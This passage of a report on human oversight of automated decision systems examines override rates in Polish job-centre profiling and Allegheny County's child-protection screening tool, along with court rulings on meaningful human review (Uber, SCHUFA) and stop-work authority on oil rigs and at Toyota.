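The evidence suggests that staff did not change so few profiles because nearly all of them were right, though nobody appears to have measured an error rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. They found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, a type of statistical model used to measure traits through questionnaires. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis.

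Flaszyńska reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office also found problems in the interviews. In most of the job centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, and the suggested answers could be interpreted in different ways. The auditors warned that this could lead to the wrong profile. Some people also gave false answers on purpose. Once the questionnaire was circulating online, those who did not want the job centre's attention could answer in a way that put them in the third profile.

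Job centres were dissatisfied as well. The ministry surveyed them in March and April 2016, and 327 replied. Of these, 44.6 per cent said that profiling did not help them direct support to people better, another 21.4 per cent found it hard to say whether it was useful, and 80.1 per cent wanted the rules changed. Some of this dissatisfaction was with the help available, as 87.8 per cent said the law allowed the wrong kinds of help for each profile. A counsellor could therefore believe that a person belonged in the third profile but that this profile offered far too little help. Changing the profile would get that person more help, but it would not correct a scoring error.

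The scheme ended for other reasons as well. In June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that some of its rules were unconstitutional because parliament had let the government decide which data the system used, instead of setting this out in a statute. Parliament abolished profiling the following year.

### Corrections that nobody recorded

The 0.58 per cent figure covers only the profiles that staff changed openly. In their later study, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

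Their earlier article shows how much room the interview gave counsellors. One question asked why the person had difficulty finding work, and its 22 possible answers included neither homelessness nor a criminal record. Some counsellors chose the closest answer for a homeless person. One would pick "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the lack of an address, and would pick a lack of job-seeking skills if she thought it was personal hygiene. Others asked further questions until they found a listed difficulty, such as poor health, that also applied. Others made sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor ticked, and the ministry advised staff to keep the list hidden in case people used it to cheat.

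The reviewer at the insurer might use a similar workaround. If she knows that the system will refuse a second physiotherapy session as a duplicate, she could enter a slightly different treatment code before running the claim. The patient would get the money and the log would show no override. Her manager would think the system rarely needed correcting, and the provider would learn nothing about the fault. The workaround may protect her from reprisal, but it also hides the evidence that would justify repairing or halting the system.

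A counsellor who steers the answers also avoids any check on her own judgement. The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match his answers, so even an open change might reflect suspicion instead of a careful reading of the case. For a homeless person, a place in the third profile could mean almost no help.

### Child-protection calls in Allegheny County

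When someone calls the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records about the family to predict, for each child, the chance of another report to the hotline and the chance that the authorities will place the child outside the home. It converts both into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the report. If any child scored 18 or more for out-of-home placement, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

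A software fault created an unplanned test of how workers use such scores. Database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. The scores were usually equal or close, but the fault sometimes changed whether a call counted as mandatory.

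They compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was introduced, with decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded calls for which the tool showed no score and those where the worker had no choice because the law required an investigation or one was already open. That left 11,802 reports, containing 27,575 records of individual children.

After the tool was introduced, workers still investigated about 45 per cent of calls, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow, but they chose different calls. Before the tool, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that its scores would have marked for mandatory investigation. Afterwards, they investigated 71 per cent of the calls it marked this way.

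The workers did not always follow the tool. They investigated 66 per cent of the calls it displayed as mandatory and, with their supervisors' approval, screened out the other 34 per cent. They screened out 43 per cent of the calls displayed as mandatory only because of the fault, so they must have screened out less than 34 per cent of the correctly marked calls. Workers could therefore tell the difference to some extent, although the screen did not show that a score was wrong.

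Workers were better at noticing risk that the tool had missed than risk it had overstated. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. When the displayed score was too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the highest band. Workers are likely to find it easier to investigate a family that the tool scored as safe than to drop a case that it scored as dangerous, because dropping it could leave a child in danger and the worker to blame. This is a guess, since the study did not examine workers' motives.

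A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the model's corrected calculation. The corrected score could still be wrong about a particular child, and a worker might have had good reason to investigate a family that the tool had marked by mistake. After each investigation, a social worker decided whether to open a case, which provides a second check that does not depend on the model. Among the investigated calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, social workers opened a case in more than half of those the tool had scored too low, and in 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that the call workers had noticed real problems. The check covers only the calls they sent for investigation, so it cannot show how many children they wrongly screened out.

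A hotline worker could not screen out a mandatory call without approval, so she had less formal authority than a Polish counsellor, who could change a profile on her own. Workers still screened out many of these calls. But the figures leave out workers who asked for approval and did not get it, and those who never asked because they expected a refusal. If there were many such workers, the 34 per cent figure understates how often workers disagreed with the tool.

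### Why hotline staff overrode more

Allegheny's 34 per cent and Poland's 0.58 per cent are not directly comparable. The Polish rate covers every profile, while the Allegheny rate covers only the highest-scoring hotline calls, where the tool recommended the most intrusive response and workers had most reason to disagree. Still, this difference is unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap, and the working conditions suggest other reasons.

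De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed the results with county staff and identified features of the job that probably helped. Workers had heard the call themselves and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They had access to the underlying records, where the information that the fault had turned into zeros was still correct, and time to check them. A Polish counsellor also met the person concerned, but usually had only a few minutes to ask and record everything.

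The last of the Allegheny features may be the hardest to keep. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job after a tool arrives will be as good at spotting its errors, and leave the question open. If they are not, an organisation's oversight could weaken as experienced staff retire, even if its rules, deadlines and treatment of people who override stay the same.

The hotline's limited capacity may have encouraged workers to override the tool. If the agency could not investigate every call, investigating one on the tool's recommendation could mean passing over another that the worker thought more serious. In Poland, agreeing with the software was the quickest way to finish an interview. Productivity pressure can therefore push people towards a system's recommendation or away from it, depending on which choice uses more of the organisation's resources.

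Earlier studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on automated advice, while having to answer to others for their decisions makes this automation bias less likely. The ministry could inspect every change Polish counsellors made to a profile, but counsellors did not have to answer for the profiles they left alone. Requiring a reason in a random sample of all cases, changed or not, would probably encourage more checking than requiring one only from counsellors who disagreed.

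De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that the Allegheny tool displayed a score with no explanation. An explanation might have helped workers notice the fault, or it might equally have satisfied them, so that they stopped opening the records that held the correct information. The claims reviewer is more at risk of the second, because the insurer's system gives her a line or two of reasons, and "duplicate of an earlier claim" sounds as if someone has already checked it.

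### What an override rate can show

An override rate sets a limit on how many errors people have caught. Nobody can correct more errors than the number of recommendations they change, so:

share of errors corrected ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 10 per cent are wrong, it makes 1,000 errors. Overseers who change 0.5 per cent of the recommendations, or 50, can correct at most 50 of those errors, or 5 per cent. At least 950 errors go through, however skilled the overseers are and whatever their reasons.

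The table applies the same calculation to Poland. Nobody knows the true error rate, so for each of several assumed rates the table shows the largest share of errors that counsellors could have corrected.

| If this share of profiles was wrong | Most that counsellors could have corrected, with 0.58% changed | With 4% changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | 100% |
| 5% | 12% | 80% |
| 10% | 6% | 40% |
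| 20% | 3% | 20% |

If the ministry's figure is right, counsellors could have corrected most of the errors only if fewer than about 1.2 per cent of profiles were wrong. That would be remarkable accuracy for a questionnaire that staff completed in a few minutes and that many respondents did not fully understand. If counsellors changed close to 4 per cent of profiles, the conclusion that they left most errors uncorrected is much weaker, because they could have caught most of them at any error rate below 8 per cent. Both columns count only open changes. If a counsellor steered the answers so that the software gave the right profile, there was no error left to correct and the log recorded no change.

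The calculation gives an upper limit on how many errors reviewers corrected, but no useful lower limit, and it does not show whether their overrides improved decisions. If reviewers at the insurer changed 10 per cent of recommendations at random, and 10 per cent were wrong, the upper limit would be all 1,000 errors, but the reviewers would correct only about 100 of them and spoil about 900 sound recommendations.

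A single override rate can also hide unequal treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They found no comparable pattern in Allegheny. After the tool was introduced there, workers investigated a larger share of the calls for which investigation should have been mandatory. That share rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children, and neighbourhood poverty seemed to make no difference.

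The formula also needs a clear definition of error. This is easy for a duplicate claim, since the patient either had two physiotherapy sessions or did not. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish such *diagnostic* tasks, where someone could in principle find out the answer, from *prognostic* ones, which predict what will happen. A forecast that a child is at high risk can be sensible even if nothing happens to that child. In prognostic work, it is fairer to judge both recommendations and overrides by whether the evidence available at the time supported them.

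### Telling the explanations apart

When overseers change very few recommendations, the system may be accurate, or they may trust it too much, lack time to check it, find the paperwork too tedious, or fear what will happen if they disagree. The override rate alone does not show which explanation is correct. Researchers could help distinguish them by independently checking the recommendations, asking overseers in confidence, and testing what changes their behaviour.

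| Explanation | Errors among accepted recommendations | What the overseer would say in confidence | What should raise the override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system | Few | She agrees, and can say why | Nothing, unless she starts making mistakes |
| Automation bias | Many, some of them obvious from the file | She agrees, without having looked closely | Having to explain decisions in both directions |
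| Too little time | Many, mostly ones that take a while to find | She did not get to the relevant page | More time for each file |
| Paperwork | Many, including ones she noticed | She disagrees, but the form takes too long | A shorter form |
| Fear of reprisal | Many, including ones she noticed | She disagrees, and expects trouble if she acts on it | Protection that she believes in |

In most workplaces, several of these reasons will apply at once. A reviewer who expects trouble for correcting a claim may stop reading the treatment notes because she sees little point in finding an error she does not intend to correct. If someone later asks about the error, she will truthfully say that she did not notice it. The records would then attribute the error to carelessness when the cause was fear, and employers would be inclined to respond with training.

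An insurer could run an experiment to separate the explanations. It would use several hundred closed claims, so that no patient could lose money. Experienced reviewers would first decide each claim without seeing the system's recommendation, and their decisions would show which recommendations were wrong. Ordinary reviewers, randomly assigned to four groups, would then decide the same claims with the recommendations in front of them. One group would work under normal conditions, one would have three times as long for each claim, one would enter decisions that managers could not trace to them, and one would have both the extra time and the anonymity.

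If the untraceable group corrected many more errors than the group under normal conditions, fear of reprisal would be a large part of the problem. If only the extra time helped, the problem would be workload. If neither change helped and there were plenty of errors to find, automation bias would be the more likely cause. The insurer could also ask some reviewers for a confidential opinion on each claim before they entered the official decision. A reviewer who privately wrote "should be paid" and then let the refusal stand would have noticed the error and chosen not to act on it. The insurer should ask only some reviewers, because the question itself would make people look harder.

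The results could still mislead, because reviewers who know they are in an experiment may check more thoroughly than usual and may not believe a promise that managers cannot trace them, especially if managers have broken such promises before. If only 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, 300 claims will contain about six errors, too few to compare four groups reliably. The insurer could plant more, but reviewers who find errors in every batch will soon start looking for them.

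Neither the Polish nor the Allegheny research made this comparison. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues had the data that are hardest to get, real cases in which they knew the score was wrong and the workers did not. But they were studying past decisions, so they could not vary how much time workers had or whether they needed a supervisor's approval. They acknowledge this and call for controlled studies of such factors, but add that deliberately showing hotline workers wrong scores in a field trial would be unethical. That objection does not apply to a study using closed files, though people may behave differently when no child's safety depends on the answer.

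The Polish research records staff's own reasons for accepting the system's results but does not count the errors they accepted. The claim that fear of reprisal suppresses overrides therefore rests on what workers told researchers. Workers may blame a supervisor or a heavy workload rather than admit that they did not check a result, but those who fear their manager may not say so to a researcher who came with the manager's permission. The evidence for lack of time is better because interview lengths and caseloads come from official statistics, not from workers' accounts of their motives.

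An employer can find out whether a low override rate is a problem without running an experiment. It can take a random sample of cases in which overseers accepted the recommendation and have someone decide them again, without showing that person what the system recommended. Suppose the insurer's reviewers change 50 of 10,000 recommendations, and 40 of those changes are right. If the recheck finds that 3 per cent of the accepted recommendations were wrong, about 300 errors got through, so the reviewers caught roughly 12 per cent of the errors. If the recheck finds no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate among accepted recommendations is probably below 1 per cent, and the low override rate is much less worrying.

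## The power to override and the power to halt

If an employer finds that its overseers accepted many wrong recommendations, it should check whether they could have corrected them before asking why they did not. A manager may have reversed corrections that the software had accepted, or a rule may have required approval from a supervisor who was not available in time.

### Formal and real authority

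The distinction between the authority an overseer has on paper and the authority they can use in practice comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its model, a manager has the right to choose a project, but a subordinate who knows more about the projects proposes one, and the manager agrees because she has no better information. The subordinate then has real authority, and he has more of it when the manager is more overloaded.

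An overseer can lose control to an AI system in the same way. The claims reviewer has the right to decide each claim, but if she has no time to read the treatment notes, she will approve what the system proposes. Her problem is mainly a lack of time. Authority here concerns what the organisation lets happen once she has read the notes and decided.

Suppose the insurer's reviewers notice 100 wrong refusals in a month. They ask a supervisor for permission to change 50 of them and let the rest go because asking takes too long or they expect a no. The supervisor approves 45, but the system later recalculates all open claims and restores the refusal in five of those. The insurer can truthfully report that it approves 90 per cent of its reviewers' requests, yet only 40 of the 100 errors have stayed corrected. To measure reviewers' real authority, an employer would need to count the errors they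 noticed but didn't ask to correct.

### Four powers

A job description that gives an overseer the power to "intervene" could mean any of four things.

| Power | At the insurer | Whose consent she may need | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one output | She turns a refusal into a payment | A supervisor's, above a certain sum | A supervisor's reversal, or a later run of the system |
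| Change outputs in one direction only | She may pay claims that the system refused, but not refuse claims that it would pay | Nobody's in the permitted direction, a supervisor's in the other | The same |
| Suspend the system | She stops it from processing claims, or claims of one type | The manager responsible for the claims queue | A restart before anyone has repaired the fault |
| Have the system withdrawn | The insurer gives it up for good | The executives', and perhaps the provider's under the contract | A replacement with the same fault |

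Overseers use the power to change a single output most often. It is also the easiest power for an employer to grant in full, because a mistaken override affects only one case. An insurer can limit the sum an overseer may pay without approval and still leave her real authority over all the smaller claims. The limit becomes a problem when it is so low that most refusals worth correcting involve claims above it.

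The power to override a system in only one direction is common and sometimes sensible. Hotline workers in Allegheny County could send any call for investigation on their own, but needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call that the screening tool had marked as mandatory. California made the opposite choice in its Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. The Act bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity and requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make those decisions. In both places the legislature or agency judged one kind of error to be worse and made it harder to commit. But an overseer who can override in only one direction cannot have a duty to correct errors in the other. If the insurer lets its reviewer refuse more than the system recommends but never pay more, she cannot help the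 patient with the physiotherapy bill, and the insurer should not describe her as a safeguard for patients.

Suspending the system is a bigger step because it affects colleagues and customers whose cases have nothing wrong with them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a way to stop them, but somebody still has to decide who may use it and what happens next. If the insurer has no staff to process claims by hand, a halt means that nobody gets paid, and a reviewer who knows this will hesitate even if she has explicit permission. The power to halt needs a fallback, such as a queue for manual review. It also needs a rule about restarting, so that the queue manager can't switch the system back on ten minutes later without looking at the fault.

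Few employers would let one overseer withdraw a system, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to. Withdrawal breaks contracts and changes many people's jobs, and a single reviewer sees too little of the system's work to judge whether it does more harm than good. She could still start the process, for instance if a set number of reports obliged management to review the system and answer in writing. Without such a rule, staff can know that a system is poor and be unable to act. For example, most Polish job centres wanted the profiling rules changed in 2016, but the profiling continued until 2019.

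### The data-protection test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data, contains a test of whether a human reviewer has meaningful authority. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows such decisions in some circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent, but she can then demand that a human intervene.

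The word "solely" gives companies a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. The Article 29 Working Party, a joint body of the EU's national data protection regulators, tried to close this loophole in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that human involvement counts under these guidelines only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider more than the automated result. A decision remains automated if a person merely applies the system's profiles without real influence on the outcome.

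At the insurer, a trainee who can change any refusal but cannot read treatment notes lacks competence, and an experienced physiotherapist whose entries count only as comments lacks authority. Neither would make the decision a human one. The requirement to look at other information also partly covers the condition of time, because a reviewer with only forty seconds cannot consider ten pages of notes.

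The test has two limits from an overseer's point of view. It concerns the power to change one decision, so a company could pass it without letting any reviewer suspend the system. It also protects the person the decision affects, so if an insurer gives its reviewer no real authority, the patient may have a complaint under Article 22, but the reviewer does not. Levitina adds that the GDPR sets no standard for the quality of human decisions. She proposes that companies assess their reviewers, including their skills and performance, in the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for automated decisions.

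### Why Uber's human review did not count

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test on 4 April 2023 in a case brought by four Uber drivers. Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their contracts and cost them an important source of income. The drivers argued that software had made the decision.

According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary on the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said its software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of its risk team then examined the case under internal protocols, which required them to consider other facts besides the software's findings. The lower court had accepted in 2021 that the two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, and that this was meaningful human intervention, as the Dutch law firm De Clercq reported.

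The appeal court disagreed about three of the drivers. It found no evidence that the risk team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose author had advised the drivers' lawyer. Four gaps in Uber's evidence seem to have decided the matter:

- Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions.
- It did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court as linking this directly to the lack of evidence of human intervention.
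- The risk team, which worked in Kraków, had not heard the three drivers before deciding.
- Uber gave no examples or figures of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and then decided, on the basis of that conversation, whether to make the deactivation permanent. This point comes from WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary to use with care, since its closing paragraph gives the opposite result from every other account.

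The remaining driver lost on this issue because Uber had interviewed him in person before deactivating his account. BDK Advokati reports that the court thought the interview made it sufficiently plausible that a human had actually intervened.

Uber lost because it could not show that anyone on the risk team had used their power to clear a driver, not because the court found that they lacked it. On paper, each member had a veto, since deactivation required them to agree. The case therefore supports the distinction between formal and real authority, but it is less useful for working out what real authority consists of. We cannot tell from it whether the employees had too many cases, feared criticism for clearing someone who later turned out to be a fraudster, or found the software convincing.

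The interview is also weaker evidence of authority than the court's reasoning suggests. An employee could listen to a driver for half an hour and still have no power to reinstate him, and the claims reviewer can correct a duplicate refusal from the file without speaking to the patient. An interview matters most when the person knows something the records leave out, such as why a driver took an odd route. An interview is good evidence that a human took part, but a company that wants to prove its reviewers have authority should be able to produce decisions they changed and show that the changes lasted.

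Placing the burden of proof on the company gives employers a reason to keep the records that overseers need. An insurer whose reviewers never changed a decision would have trouble meeting that burden, however impressive its protocols. Ponce Del Castillo (2023), in *Regulating algorithmic management in the Platform Work Directive*, wanted the EU to go further and presume that a platform's decisions are fully automated unless the platform demonstrates meaningful human intervention. A company might respond by encouraging a few harmless reversals to improve its figures. A regulator could reduce that risk by looking at which decisions the reviewers changed and who had complained about the rest.

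Uber maintained that its process included meaningful human review, and said that the rulings concerned only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. PPC Land reports that the conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, the fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these deactivations, which makes them simpler than the case before the appeal court, where two employees had at least been assigned to look. Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

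### Scores on which others rely

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which the human decision-maker worked for a different company from the one that ran the software. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but would not disclose the factors and their weights. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

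The Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not, because it did not know how the scoring worked.

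The score can settle the matter even if the loan officer in such a bank has complete formal authority to lend to a person with a low score. The ruling is based on what happens to applicants in practice, so it points the same way as the Uber judgment. It also makes it harder for a company that sells AI recommendations to avoid responsibility by arguing that its customers' staff make the decisions. If the insurer bought its claims system as a service, and its reviewers nearly always followed the system's recommendations, the provider might be the one making automated decisions. A low override rate alone would not prove this, because the reviewers might be checking every file and agreeing with accurate recommendations. Later cases will have to settle how far the ruling extends beyond credit scores.

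In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time"), a Dutch case note, Metikoš (2023) criticises the Amsterdam court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. On the court's reading, an employer that gives its reviewers real authority takes its decisions out of Article 22 of the GDPR, and the affected person loses her right under the GDPR to learn how the algorithm worked, though it may still have shaped the result. Metikoš prefers the broader reading of the Austrian regulator, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. The broader reading would also help overseers, because an applicant who has received a proper explanation can point out errors that the overseer missed.

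### Nurses who have to ask

Senator Ed Markey told a US Senate committee that some nurses need permission from a supervisor "three floors away" to override clinical software, MeriTalk reported. He was introducing his Right to Override Act and said he had heard this from health workers, but he did not name a hospital.

*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article by Lisa Bannon, describes how Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that a patient might have sepsis. She believed the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can cause the kind of blood count that the system treated as a sign of infection. The hospital's rules required her to follow its sepsis protocol and take blood. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she turned out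 to be mistaken. She drew the blood, although this exposed the patient to a small risk of infection and added to his bill.

This is one nurse's account in a newspaper. It shows that such a rule existed at a large hospital and influenced what an experienced nurse did, but not how common such rules are or how often nurses who follow them are right about the alerts.

Requiring permission has some advantages. Sepsis can kill within hours, and a missed case is far worse than an unnecessary blood test. In many hospitals a nurse would need a doctor's order to depart from a treatment protocol even if no software were involved. A second opinion may also catch a nurse's mistake. If an experienced colleague answers the phone in two minutes and listens to the nurse's reasons, the patient is probably safer than if the nurse decided alone.

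The bigger problem is that Beebe needed approval to disagree with the system but not to agree with it, so the hospital checked her judgement only when it differed from the software's. A nurse on a busy ward will also be tempted to skip the call and obey the system. The hospital would then receive almost no requests to override, and the rule would seem to work well.

If the system's instruction stays in force while the nurse waits for a doctor to cancel it, she has only a right to complain, and the doctor has the power to override. If she can put the instruction on hold while she asks, she can prevent harm, as long as waiting is safe. Waiting is often unsafe after a sepsis alert, and the hospital would do better to have a doctor come to the bedside at once. Putting an unnecessary blood test on hold would do very little harm.

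If the hospital requires the nurse to get permission before overriding the system, she cannot have a duty to override it on her own, but she can still have a duty to ask, provided that somebody will answer in time. If she explains that the patient has leukaemia and the doctor still insists on the unnecessary test, the doctor is largely responsible for it. The hospital also cannot call her the final safeguard, because that role belongs to whoever can refuse permission.

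### Stop-work authority

Hazardous industries have long given ordinary workers a power to halt. Stop-work authority, for example, lets any worker stop a job they believe is dangerous. The US rule for offshore oil and gas, 30 CFR 250.1930, dates from 2013, when the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement expanded the safety rules it had inherited from the period after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

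The rule requires operators to give all personnel the responsibility and authority, "without fear of reprisal", to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent risk or danger, meaning a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the work must ensure that it stops in an orderly and safe way. Work may resume only when the person on the facility with "ultimate work authority" determines that the danger does not exist or has passed, and the decision must be documented in writing. Operators must also train new staff in the procedure and review it at safety meetings.

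The rule thus lets anyone stop the job but only one person restart it. A roustabout, one of the rig's general labourers, can stop it without persuading the manager, who must record a decision before work resumes. The roustabout's authority lasts until someone has considered the danger, which is as long as he needs it. It would be excessive to let him keep the job stopped after a competent person had looked into his concern and found it mistaken.

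The threshold is high, however, and the rule does not cover a worker who merely thinks a job is being done badly. The high threshold matters for the comparison with AI because most errors in claims, credit or recruitment create no imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 workers and starting one of the largest oil spills in history. BP operated the well, and Transocean owned the rig. Transocean already told its crew that anyone could stop a job for safety reasons, so the 2013 federal rule would not have given them any new formal power.

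They seem not to have used it mainly because they did not realise how much danger they were in. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, describes a test the crew ran that evening to find out whether cement had sealed the well. They reduced the pressure inside it and watched whether it rose again, which would mean that oil or gas was getting in. They let the pressure out of the drill pipe three times, and each time it rose again, the last time to 1,400 pounds per square inch. One supervisor was convinced that something was wrong, but his shift ended. His relief explained the reading as a harmless side effect of the heavy drilling mud, and BP's representatives eventually accepted a reassuring result from a different pipe. The commission found that neither the companies nor the regulator had a standard procedure for running or interpreting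 the test.

In a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks earlier, 46 per cent thought that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The question was about other people's fears, and the same survey found the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety. The 46 per cent figure shows that not everyone trusted the written promise, but it cannot show that fear kept anyone silent on 20 April.

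After the explosions, crew members on the bridge discussed whether to disconnect the rig from the well. According to the commission's account, a subsea engineer at the control panel said that he needed permission. A senior Transocean manager gave it, someone shouted that only the offshore installation manager could approve, and the installation manager, injured and half blinded, then told them to go ahead. Anyone on the rig could stop a job, but the crew spent part of the emergency working out whose consent they needed to disconnect. The disconnection failed, probably because the explosion had already damaged the equipment, so the delay may have made no difference.

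The disaster suggests that a power to halt does little for workers who lack a clear criterion for using it. The supervisor who doubted the test could have insisted on stopping, but he had no written standard to cite, and a colleague had a plausible explanation. Similarly, if the insurer tells its reviewers to halt the AI system "in case of malfunction" without defining the term, a confident engineer can explain away most of their suspicions.

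### The cord at Toyota

Any worker on a Toyota assembly line who finds a problem can pull a cord or press a button beside the line. This lights a signal board and summons the team leader while the car keeps moving, but does not usually stop the line. The line stops when the car reaches the end of that work area unless the leader has fixed the problem and cancelled the alarm.

Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard Business School case study, *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992), describes the company's plant in Kentucky, where a worker on average pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Workers could pull it routinely, without being certain, because most pulls did not stop production. Somebody also responded every time. When a team leader arrives within seconds, workers learn that asking for help is normal. People who file reports and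 hear nothing learn to stop filing them.

The same people can behave very differently under different management. General Motors closed its factory in Fremont, California, in 1982. Two years later it reopened the plant as a joint venture with Toyota, called NUMMI, which hired many of the former workers. In *This American Life*'s radio documentary *NUMMI* (2010), they recall that under General Motors the line did not stop for anything, and that under Toyota's system they could stop it themselves. The quality of the cars improved greatly, but the power to stop the line cannot take all the credit, because much else changed at the same time, including training, teamwork and job security. General Motors later tried to copy parts of the system at its Van Nuys plant, near Los Angeles, with far less success. The documentary describes managers there whose pay still depended on the number of cars they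 produced.

Studies of stop-work programmes in other industries also examine the conditions around the formal right to stop. *"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done"* (Weber, MacGregor, Provan and colleagues, 2018) looks at what helps and hinders workers in stopping unsafe jobs, and its title describes the problem of a purely formal power rather well. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, treat stopping as part of a wider choice about how to do a job. If they are right, counting formal stoppages will miss much of what a good programme achieves, since a worker who pauses to change the method and then carries on may never report stopping.

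### A rig, a production line and a desk

Reviewing AI recommendations resembles these jobs in that the person closest to the work often notices the fault first, and stopping costs money that someone else has to answer for. The comparison is loose in other ways.

| | Drilling rig | Production line | Claims desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the worker can notice | A pressure reading, a leak, a smell of gas | A part that does not fit | A wrong refusal in one file |
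| Who suffers if nobody stops | The crew, and the coast | The next worker, or the buyer | A patient she will probably never meet |
| What a halt costs | An idle rig, hired by the day | Cars the factory does not build | Delay for everyone, including people with sound claims |
| Who restarts | The person with ultimate work authority | The team leader | Whoever the insurer decides |

A rig worker who stops a job may save his own life, which gives him a strong motive that the reviewer lacks. The reviewer's main difficulty, though, is seeing the problem. One person can see a loose part, but a reviewer can't tell from a single file whether a wrong refusal is an isolated mistake or one of hundreds.

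An invented example shows how hard it is for one person to tell whether the system has got worse. Suppose the insurer has 30 reviewers, each of whom sees 20 claims for repeat treatment a day. The system normally refuses 2 per cent of these claims wrongly, and an update raises the figure to 10 per cent. Assume that the reviewers spot every wrong refusal and that errors occur independently. A reviewer expects 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 wrong refusals on a normal day and 2 after the update. But she will also see two or more on about 6 per cent of normal days, by chance. The probability that at least one of the 30 reviewers does so on a given normal day is 1 − 0.94³⁰, or about 84 per cent. If each of them halted the system whenever she saw two or more wrong refusals in a day, it would stop on most normal days, even though its error rate had not changed.

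Together, the reviewers would normally find about 12 wrong refusals a day, and after the update about 60, a rise that chance could not plausibly explain. The insurer therefore needs a way to combine what they notice, and Toyota's cord is a better model for this than the offshore rule. Each reviewer could flag a suspected fault with one click, and a colleague who can see everyone's flags would have to respond. If nobody responded within, say, half an hour, the system would stop processing that type of claim by default, so a single reviewer could cause a halt only if the insurer ignored her.

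For some faults, the reviewer should be able to halt the system herself without counting cases first. Sending one patient's medical records to the wrong address is enough, as is refusing every claim for an hour. The insurer would have to describe such faults in advance. The companies at the Deepwater Horizon well failed to do this for a bad pressure test.

A halt at a desk can also be narrower than a halt on a rig. The insurer could let the system keep approving payments for repeat treatments and hold back only the refusals until a person had read the notes. Patients with sound claims would still be paid on time, and if the reviewer turned out to be wrong about the fault, the insurer would have sent its refusal letters a few days late.

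## Time, quotas and conformity targets

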